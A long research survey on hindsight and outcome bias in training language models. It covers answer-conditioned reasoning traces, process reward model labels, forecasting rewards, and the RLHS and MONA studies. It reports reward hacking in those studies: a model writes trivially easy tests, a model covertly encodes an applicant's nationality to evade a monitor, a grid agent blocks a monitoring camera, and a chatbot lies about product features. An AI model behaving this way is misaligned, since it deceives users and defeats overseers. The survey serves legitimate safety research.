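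Peng and colleagues treat the fall on AIME from 70.0% to 33.3% as striking evidence that answer-conditioned traces teach harmful habits. But they did not use AIME to test a model trained on the same requests with reasoning written *without* the answer. They acknowledge that the training data contained little mathematics of this difficulty, and a model can lose skill at competition problems after heavy training on other material.

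The only comparison with forward reasoning used ArenaHard and a smaller set of 16,000 requests. Models trained on ordinary forward reasoning scored 45.2, and those trained on plain answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0, so hindsight lowered the score by about one point, if at all. Models trained on skeleton traces scored 48.2, so the benefit of seeing the answer can outweigh the harm on open-ended requests.

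Training on reasoning written without the answer in view can also harm a model. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct reasoning from a larger model that had not seen the answers. The fine-tuned model's average score on three mathematics competitions fell by 5.65 points. That is much less than the drop Peng and colleagues found, and the models and data differ, but some of their drop could have happened without any hindsight. The difference between plain traces (33.3%) and skeleton traces (44.2%) is better evidence that dependence on the answer matters, because both sets came from the same requests and answers.

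### Teachers who can solve a problem but miss the mistake

Self-distillation assumes that a teacher with the solution will give better guidance. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested this assumption on three sizes of Qwen3. They began with problems that the model had failed in all twelve attempts, then checked whether it could correctly complete an attempt that already contained an error. The table shows the share of correct completions.

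| Model | Hard problems, no solution | Hard problems, with solution | After an error, no solution | After an error, with solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 40.5% | 48.5% | 74.5% |
| 4B | 1.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 88.5% |
| 8B | 0.0% | 58.6% | 63.0% | 88.5% |

A solution to a different problem gave almost no help, so the model was using the solution's content, but often by copying it. When the researchers reviewed the improvements on hard problems, they found that a third closely reproduced the supplied solution and fewer than half were self-contained derivations.

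They then asked the teacher models to judge whether a student's partial attempt was correct so far. With the solution in view, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of attempts that contained an error. The two larger models did worse than they had without the solution. Formatting explains some of the failure, because between 3% and 21% of replies had no readable verdict and counted as wrong. But formatting is unlikely to explain all of it, since the same models could finish the problem correctly in most cases. A teacher can do that without locating the mistake, by abandoning the student's work and solving the problem again from the supplied solution.

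This differs from outcome bias, because nobody had told the teachers that the student's attempt had failed. Knowing a solution's final answer evidently doesn't make a model check someone else's steps carefully, which matters to anyone who wants such a teacher to label steps for a process reward model.

Students also learned well from teachers that had no solution. Qwen3 can work through a problem in a long thinking section before it replies, or reply directly. Qiu and Agarwal used a teacher in thinking mode and a student in direct mode. After 100 training steps, students of the teacher without the solution scored higher on five competitions than students of the teacher with it, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for the three model sizes. The smallest difference could be due to chance. Earlier in training, students of the teacher with the solution led by one to two points.

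A student can improve even when its teacher is the same model and neither has the solution. Qiu and Agarwal attribute the gain to the difference in mode, since a teacher set to think gives different predictions from a student set to answer directly. They call this *reasoning arbitrage*. A student's improvement under a teacher with privileged information therefore doesn't prove that the information helped. When they tested the students in thinking mode, teachers with and without the privileged information produced similar results.

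### When the solution does help

In some comparisons, students improve slightly more when their teacher has the solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, gave teachers six versions of the solution to each problem, from the bare answer to a complete trace of nearly 5,000 tokens. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had improved by 1.8 points on problems of the kind used in training when its teacher had no solution, and by 1.7 points when the teacher had the answer to a different problem. A polished solution raised the gain to 3.1 points, but the 1.3-point benefit was not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points halfway through training.

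The student's own writing during training mattered more than the material the teacher read. Those gains came from students that practised with short, direct answers. When the students practised with long thinking instead, the same teachers and solutions made both models worse. This fits a result that Robert and Qader cite, in which privileged information reduced the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% but helped models trained only to follow instructions.

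It also complicates the explanation based on doubt. Zhang and colleagues found that teachers with solutions lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "but" in both setups, including the one where students improved. When the researchers weakened the training signal on those words, students used them about as often as before. Suppressing doubt may hurt only in long reasoning, where a student needs to abandon failed approaches, because direct answers contain less doubt to begin with. That would reconcile these results with Kim and colleagues' penalty experiment, but neither study tested it.

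Qiu and Agarwal report clearer evidence that showing the teacher the solution can help. They tested Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original model's behaviour. Teacher and student were both in thinking mode, so without the solution the teacher would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing, and any gain had to come from the solution. Purified OPSD ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting model, while standard OPSD ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below it.

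Whether the solution is right may matter little. Radevski and colleagues showed the teacher a larger model's reasoning that ended in either the right or the wrong answer. Average scores on the mathematics competitions rose by 1.95 points in both cases. On problems with images, they rose by 3.7 points with correct reasoning and 3.0 with incorrect. When the teacher instead saw correct reasoning from the student's own model, the gains were only about one point.

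So the students apparently benefited more from a better solver's methods than from knowing the result. However, the design favoured this outcome. The larger model had solved every one of these problems at least once, so its wrong attempts were probably close to correct. And 69% of the students' practice responses hit the length limit before they stated an answer, so a wrong final answer could do little harm.

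Another promising approach uses the solution only where the student went wrong. Robert and Qader describe a study by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic model copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones. Students did 5.3 points better when their teacher read this critique instead of the reference solution. Reading the full solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including in steps that were already right, while reading the critique changed them only at the errors. A fair reviewer of the waiter's case would do something similar, keeping the reasonable steps of the original advice and adding the overlooked letter about his hours.

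### Keeping only the hindsight that a solver can use

People often learn from a solution by asking what idea would have led them to it. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) proposes training a model to do the same. The model would learn three tasks together: extracting ideas from a problem and its solution, predicting those ideas from the problem alone, and solving the problem given the ideas. The ideas range from a broad strategy, such as "use induction", to a detailed plan.

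Where a program can check solutions, they add a filter. The model extracts several sets of ideas from one solution. A solver then attempts the problem repeatedly with each set but without the solution, and training keeps the set with the highest success rate if that rate passes a threshold. An idea that only makes sense to someone who has read the solution should fail this test, because it wouldn't help the solver. STaR's filter is weaker because it only checks whether the reasoning ends at the right answer, which a model that can see the answer will nearly always manage.

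The researchers have written the software, for proofs in the Lean proof checker, but have not yet reported results. The filter can also reward a plan for giving the solution away, so the most detailed plan might score best even if nobody could have thought of it beforehand. To discourage this, the researchers prompt the model to avoid hindsight. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction may be least effective where compliance is hardest to check. A stricter filter would also test whether a model that had seen only the problem could have come up with the idea.

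### From mathematics to judgments and clinical notes

None of these experiments trained a model on court judgments or clinical notes, and there are reasons to expect both more and less harm from training on those records. Robert and Qader take a useful test from robotics, where privileged information is safe if the student can recover it from what it perceives in use. In one successful experiment, a driving program that knew the exact position of every object taught another that had only a camera. This worked because the images showed where the objects were. When a teacher acts on something the student cannot perceive, the student learns a poor imitation.

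A mathematics problem passes this test in principle, since the answer follows from the question. A student may not yet be able to find a difficult solution, but every step in it can be justified from the problem. The waiter's claim fails the test because nothing he had in December 2025 could establish that the tribunal would settle on 20 hours a week. Reasoning that concludes from his papers that he was certain to lose must therefore contain an unsupported step or a fact from later. His papers supported only a probability, and a model trained on reasoning that arrives confidently at known verdicts would not learn to stop there. This suggests that answer-conditioned traces could do more damage in law than in mathematics.

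Medical records have a similar problem. Before a diagnosis, a doctor's notes may list several possible causes of a fever, but a discharge summary written afterwards can go straight from the fever to sepsis. A model trained mainly on summaries would see fewer of the abandoned possibilities, which are like "maybe" and "wait" in written reasoning.

However, much of the damage in mathematics came from losing the ability to search through long chains of steps and backtrack from mistakes, which some judgments need little of. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. They tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. The predictions had an AUROC between 0.993 and 0.998 on whether a social action was acceptable, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on whether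 a conclusion followed from its premises.

Written reasoning also improved accuracy on the logic questions in four of the five models, but made little difference on the social ones. If a model has effectively decided on an answer before it starts to write, its reasoning is already a justification, so training on reasoning written with the answer in view has less real search to destroy. The justification can also be false. When Cox and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to favour the wrong answer, one model supported that answer by stating that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player.

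The questions were short, and the models are now old. A tribunal claim involves both kinds of work: calculating an hourly wage takes several steps, while deciding whether a witness "prevaricated" may be closer to a snap judgment. Task variety also matters, since Kim and colleagues found that a model could stop hesitating with little loss in performance when the tasks were few and repetitive. Tribunals hear the same types of claim repeatedly, but the evidence differs each time, and it isn't clear whether the repetition or the variation would matter more for a model.

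Mathematics also has a clear measure of success, which judgments lack. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three claims about models of human decisions that people often conflate. *Decision prediction* means predicting the choice correctly. *Rationale generation* means giving a coherent and plausible account of the choice. *Decision explanation* means identifying what produced it. A model can do the first two without the third by predicting from correlations and then adding a persuasive story.

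A model may correctly predict that a doctor will order antibiotics and give a rationale that mentions the patient's fever and high lactate. To claim that the model has explained the decision, a developer would need evidence that the lactate result influenced the doctor, such as records showing that she opened it before placing the order. If she opened it afterwards, the rationale may still be medically sound, but it isn't why she ordered the antibiotics. Wang requires evidence that suits the particular claim and rules out a rival that simply writes reasons after learning the decision.

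A judge's published reasons are the official justification for the result, and lawyers can properly treat them that way. They are weaker evidence of how the judge came to believe one witness over another. A developer can therefore train a model on them to write clear justifications for settled decisions, with little worry about hindsight. But teaching a model to reach decisions requires reasoning that still works when the result is unknown.

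One check Wang suggests is to swap the outcome. A developer could give a trained model the waiter's papers with a note that he lost and ask why, then do the same in a fresh run with a note that he won. If the model is equally confident both times and presents the evidence as pointing clearly to the stated result, it is rationalizing. A better model would give the missing log and the 25-hour letter the same weight in both runs and describe either result as having been possible.

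## Outcome labels for reward models and step-by-step supervision

Developers who avoid reasoning written after the outcome can still use the outcome itself as a label. To build a reward model, developers usually have people compare a language model's answers, then train the reward model to predict which answers people prefer (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). With closed cases, a developer could skip the comparisons and label whichever decision turned out better as the preferred one. This takes almost no extra work because the results are already on file, but it makes luck part of the training signal.

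### One result for each decision

Suppose a sound choice succeeds 85% of the time and a poor one 60%, and the two results are independent. The developer sees one result from each and prefers the choice that succeeded.

| | Poor choice succeeds | Poor choice fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound choice succeeds | 51% | 34% |
| Sound choice fails | 9% | 6% |

Only the 43% of pairs with different results produce a preference. In 21% of those (0.09/0.43), the poor choice succeeded and the sound one failed, so the label favours the poor choice.

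A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs would still learn the right order, because the sound choice wins 79% of the untied ones. But the model has to generalise across the pairs, and a large model can instead memorise which individual decisions won. The developer can also average each choice's results before comparing them. With ten results per choice, the poor choice comes out ahead in about 6% of untied comparisons, and with fifty, in about 0.1%.

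Averaging over many outcomes isn't possible for rare, high-stakes decisions. Suppose a sound choice ends in disaster once in 1,000 times and a reckless one once in 100. After 100 decisions of each kind, there is still a one-in-three chance that neither has led to a disaster, which would leave the two records identical. Few such decisions are similar enough to pool anyway. The decision to take off from Dryden, for example, was made with ice on the wings and no way to restart the engines, and there aren't a hundred cases like it to average over.

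Averaging outcomes over many cases removes the effect of luck, but not the bias from how cases are assigned. If a hospital sends its sickest patients to its best surgeon, that surgeon's patients may die more often than anyone else's. A reward model trained on those outcomes would then rank the surgeon too low, and more data would only reinforce the error.

### Step labels from final answers

Process reward models need a label for every step, and people who can check steps are expensive. The most common substitute for human labels uses the known final answer. A developer cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of the finished versions reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step. A "soft" label is the share of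 continuations that reach the right answer, and a "hard" label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

Both labels depend on whether the finishing model tends to succeed after a step, while a process reward model should judge whether the step is valid, meaning that it follows from what came before. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip, but the finishing model corrects it in 20% of attempts. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the wrong step will usually be labeled "correct". Now suppose a step is valid, but the remaining work is so hard that the model succeeds in only 10% of attempts. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the valid step is then labeled an error. As *SCAN* (2025) explains, a process reward model trained on such labels estimates the finishing model's chance of success.

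Requiring more successes before marking a step correct means that fewer wrong steps are marked correct, but more correct steps are marked wrong. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold, performance got worse, so they kept the rule that one success is enough. However, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps marked correct on very few successes act like mislabelled examples, because those successes often come from a later correction. Both findings could be right if it is best to leave doubtful steps out of training instead of marking them wrong.

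*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that hard labels agreed with human step labels only 61–67% of the time. Using a bigger model to finish the solutions didn't help. Labels from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the human labels about 66% of the time, compared with 63% for a general model with 32 billion. Stronger models may finish more solutions from valid steps, but they also recover from more of the wrong steps.

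The effect on the finished reward model depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on three kinds of label. They tested each version on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. They also had each version pick the best of eight solutions and checked only the final answer.

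| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | F1 at finding the first error | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Another model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors and used the least data, yet the ranking reverses in the last column. Those differences are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did slightly better than any of the three models (66.2%). A reward model also loses nothing in the last column for overlooking a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer. In such solutions, a model trained on a public set of sampled labels found the error 3.8% of the time, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels. A developer who tuned a reward model only on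 which solutions it picks could end up with one that mostly judges the final answer.

In mathematics, a perfect solver continuing from a valid step would always reach the right answer. In the waiter's claim, even the best adviser could have continued from the reasonable estimate of 25 hours a week and still lost. A developer would also need to simulate the tribunal's decision in each continuation, because the real tribunal decided only once.

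### Repairing the labels

One way to reduce errors in sampled labels is to check them against a judge model. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5.

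Xie and colleagues used a judge model to find the lucky recoveries. It read each continuation that reached the correct answer, and if the continuation had explicitly corrected the step being labeled, they counted it as a failure for that step. This raised the reward model's F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the reward model in rounds, replacing any label that differed greatly from the model's score with that score, which raised F1 to 57.4. This second stage could entrench the model's mistakes, so it depends on the first stage having removed most of the bad labels.

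A cruder way to get step labels is to copy the final verdict back to every step. If the answer is wrong, every step counts as wrong, including seven valid steps before a slip in the eighth. This is outcome bias adopted as a labelling rule. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, made it usable by giving the model a way to express doubt. For each step, the model divides its probability between "right", "wrong" and a "buffer":

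p(right) + p(wrong) + p(buffer) = 1

Training pushes p(right) + p(buffer) towards 1 when the final answer is right, and p(wrong) + p(buffer) towards 1 when it is wrong. The model can therefore assign a valid step from a failed solution to the buffer and avoid most of the penalty. The researchers randomly leave the buffer out of the sum to stop the model from assigning every step to it. They also remove the buffer for the last step and give that step extra weight.

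With 20% of the training data, the F1 score was 28.5 without these two additions, 34.3 with the random omission, and 49.1 with both. Most of the gain came from emphasising the last step, where the final verdict is most likely to be the correct label. With all the data, FreePRM scored 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on sampled labels for the same collection of problems. But its score fell from 49.1 with 20% of the data to 41.7 with 40%, so training runs evidently vary a lot, and a gap of a few points means little.

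Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, did without outcomes altogether. They put a plus or minus sign after each step and measured how probable a language model found those signs. If the first error is at step j, the score is

log p(minus after step j) + the sum of log p(plus) over the earlier steps

The best guess for the first error is the position with the highest score. Scoring several solutions together made these guesses more reliable, and the researchers trained a process reward model to produce them. The reward model's F1 averaged about 48 over the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately, but was still well below that of the best models trained with labels.

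The unsupervised version did better as a reward for training other models. One 7-billion-parameter mathematics model learned to exploit a version trained on human step labels, which collapsed within 50 training iterations. The unsupervised version lasted the whole run, although both failed on a general model of the same size. Without outcome labels, a lucky result can't contaminate the signal directly. But the signal is only as good as the language model's own judgment, and if that model's training data included how a case ended, hindsight can still affect its judgment.

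### Checking steps in order to predict the result

A model can also learn to check the steps of a solution without any step labels, using only outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called TIPS. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks the step marks, but the training reinforces everything the model wrote in reaching a correct prediction, including the marks.

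With 3,200 solutions, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted without special training, scored about 79. In a comparison on a related model, the gain was 13.9 points with written reasoning and 0.7 without it. Unlike the informed teachers that missed students' errors, this evaluator doesn't have the solution, so it has to work out whether the answer is right, and checking the steps is a good way to do that.

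Fan and colleagues also worked out when the method should succeed. Let Y be the outcome, S the true validity of each step, R what the model grasps before it starts reasoning, and e its error rate in predicting the outcome. The information about S in the written reasoning is at least

H(Y|R) − H(e) − H(Y|S,R)

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The guarantee is strong when the outcome is hard to see at a glance, the model predicts it well, and the validity of the steps nearly settles it. Mathematics meets the last condition, but decisions under uncertainty don't. Take a training set in which half the decisions are the 85% kind and half the 60% kind, and suppose the model can't tell anything at a glance. The results carry 0.85 bits of uncertainty, and 0.79 bits remain for someone who knows exactly which decisions were sound. Even an evaluator that somehow predicted every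 result would be guaranteed to have written down only 0.06 bits about soundness.

The experiments support this. On tasks where AI agents use tools, success depends less directly on the validity of each step, and TIPS improved average accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points. On one of the four task sets, one model got worse. Weaker models can also learn a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting whether math answers were right, while its marking of individual steps improved at first and then got worse. In court records, phrases such as "failed to prove" would be an even easier shortcut.

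### Forecasts scored against later events

Where sound steps leave the result open, outcomes are better suited to teaching probabilities. The usual reward is the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is the average of (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A model that says 0.7 pays a penalty of 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so on average it pays

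0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model's forecast is penalized by its squared error. A model that forecasts 1 gets no penalty 70% of the time and a penalty of 1 the other 30%, for an average of 0.30. For any forecast p, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest at the true probability. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a forecaster graded by such a rule does best by reporting its actual probability estimate.

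Luck still affects each grade, but across many forecasts it no longer rewards the wrong behaviour. Other rewards lack this property. If the reward were the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the expected reward here would be 0.3 + 0.4p, and the model would do best by always claiming certainty. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on stated confidence, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that it will make models overconfident.

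*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model trained in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), an environment that replays the news by date. On each forecast date it could search only articles available by then, and it had to give a probability for every possible answer. It forecast most questions on several dates, so several predictions made with different information were graded against the same result. All the events came after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the results.

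On 230 later events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6's with high reasoning effort. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers, and spreading the probability evenly across them would score 0.771. The market's prices were still clearly better than any of the models' forecasts.

To find out what had improved, the researchers had different models forecast from the same fixed sets of articles. The articles the trained model found lowered the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, and it still led by 0.035 with no articles. So it had mostly learned to state better probabilities, and more than half of that improvement didn't depend on reading the articles.

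Training on several dates per question also beat training on one (0.626 against 0.668), especially for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. But the one-date version had only about a quarter as many distinct examples, so the difference may be partly due to the amount of data.

Even with a proper score, the training algorithm can distort a model's probabilities. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used here, normally compares a group of attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's guesses cluster around it. As the guess changes, the score changes at a rate of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 if it doesn't. Scores therefore vary less within the group when the event happens, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation gives those cases extra weight. By Ye and colleagues'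 formula, the weights become 0.7/0.6 and 0.3/1.4, and training pulls the model towards 0.84 instead of 0.7. As the guesses rise, that target rises too. In their experiments, skipping the division gave better probabilities without a significant change in how often the top answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

The choice of proper score also matters, although all proper scores reward reporting the true probability. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them on the same model and data. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score and the best separation of events that happened from those that didn't, while training on the logarithmic score gave the best-calibrated probabilities. On open-ended questions, a proper score can discourage a model from attempting an answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning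 to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained only on the Brier score answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated confidence, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that the answers to old questions may have been in the model's pretraining data. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this by training on live events and giving the reward once they have happened. That would work for pending tribunal claims too, but each label would take months to arrive.

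A well-trained forecaster of wage claims could estimate the waiter's odds, but it could not determine whether settling would have been wiser, because the record shows only what followed from the choice he made. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message sent to one department, where the result shows whether that department was the right one but, if it wasn't, doesn't show which one was.

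### Showing evaluators the consequences

Most advice can't be checked by a program or against a dated event. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers then rely on learned reward models and AI judges, whose scores are only proxies for what the developer wants. People who rate advice as soon as they receive it are also guessing how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess.

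In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to show evaluators the consequences before they give a rating. They built simulated shops in which the chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer could not. A language model played the customer, asked questions, and decided what, if anything, to buy. In the standard condition, it rated the chatbot right after the conversation, while in the hindsight condition it first learned from a simulation whether the purchase met its requirements. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each task.

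A separate score measured the customer's real benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell. One such chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did. Its counterpart trained with hindsight said that none of them had it.

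The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the two kinds of chatbot.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can reward misleading advice, and that knowing the consequences can correct those ratings.

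But luck had almost no effect on the outcomes in these shops. The chatbot could see whether a television had 8K resolution, so a bad purchase was good evidence that it had misled the customer or failed to warn them. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the outcome revealed actor information. The result doesn't show that evaluators should see the outcome when a sound recommendation can fail by chance, as in the bypass operation with an 8% risk of death. The study with people also didn't test a chatbot trained by evaluators who saw the product table but not the purchase. Such evaluators could have caught the lie about 8K without hindsight.

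### Rewarding foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping outcomes out of the reward. They are concerned about *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in a later one. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful it looks for the future, regardless of what actually happens later. The agent can still act on long-term plans, but only those the overseer can see are useful.

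In the first of three experiments on MONA, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so it earned high rewards for code that failed a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its code was better.

The second setting is closer to judging from records. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training produced a model that never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through the summary's tone. The summary was favourable when the applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned slightly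 more than she spent, but it stressed how little money was left over when an otherwise identical teacher was English. The model then rejected applicants whose summaries sounded negative. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

The third environment was a simple grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent trained to look far ahead learned to block the camera monitoring the hole and push in two boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

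The supervision was the same for both methods in the first two settings, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of a loan summary with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The hidden code came back, because summaries that secretly conveyed nationality led to better results. Labelling a step by sampling continuations has the same structure, and Farquhar and colleagues advise against it.

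An agent trained with MONA usually earns less measured reward, and it won't discover good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as flattering the user or telling a customer that a television has 8K resolution. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and meant it for much more capable ones. An overseer's foresight can also be wrong, although in the grid world even quite noisy foresight worked if the agent could look a few steps ahead.

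Liang and colleagues' method and Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with the fixed decision maker address different failures, although Farquhar and colleagues present their experiment as a warning about the method. Hindsight helped when the adviser knew something the evaluator didn't, and did harm when the model being trained could influence the result that would later be used to grade it. A model that only grades closed cases can't change how they ended, so this harm applies mainly to agents that act, in the world or in a simulation. But as the loan data show, if past results depended on something a fair decision must ignore, a model trained on those results will learn to use it, even if it only grades closed cases.

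### A labelling procedure for closed cases

A developer can use both foresight and outcomes from a closed case by keeping them in separate scores:

1. **Rebuild the file as of decision time.** For the waiter in December 2025, it would hold his bank payments, his letter claiming 25 hours a week, and the director's earlier letter saying 20. It would leave out the judgment and any summary made from it.
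2. **Grade the decision from that file.** The grader marks each step of the advice, estimates the chance of winning, and lists any documents a careful adviser would have asked for.
3. **Lock the grade.** The developer stores it with a date before anyone reveals the result to the grader.
4. **Record the outcome as a separate score.** "Lost" goes in its own field. If the grader had said 60%, the Brier penalty is 0.36. If the result exposes a real oversight, a reviewer adds a dated note that cites a document from before the decision, and the original grade stays as it was.

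The step grades can then train a process reward model, and the outcomes can train a forecaster under a proper scoring rule. Combining the grades and outcomes into one score would reintroduce outcome bias.

Researchers have tested some parts of this approach more than others. Scoring predictions separately against later results has the best support, which comes from the forecasting experiments. Those experiments also show that rebuilding a file by date works for news, where every article has a date, and Medvedeva and colleagues did something similar with early court documents. Filtering hospital data by storage time should do the same job, but this is an untested recommendation. The psychology experiments support blind grading by people, because they included groups who didn't know the outcome. A developer who uses an AI grader also has to check that it hasn't memorized the case.

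Locking has weaker support because neither the research behind sequential unmasking nor Chen and colleagues' audit separately measured the benefit of writing a grade down first. Nobody seems to have run all four steps on court or clinical records and trained a reward model on the result.

The first step is probably the easiest to get wrong, because whoever rebuilds the file may know how the case ended. Someone assembling the waiter's papers today would look for the director's letter only because the judgment mentions it. A fixed rule would prevent this selection, such as including every document either side held on that date and marking which ones the waiter had. If documents no longer exist, the developer should mark the file as incomplete instead of filling the gaps from the judgment.
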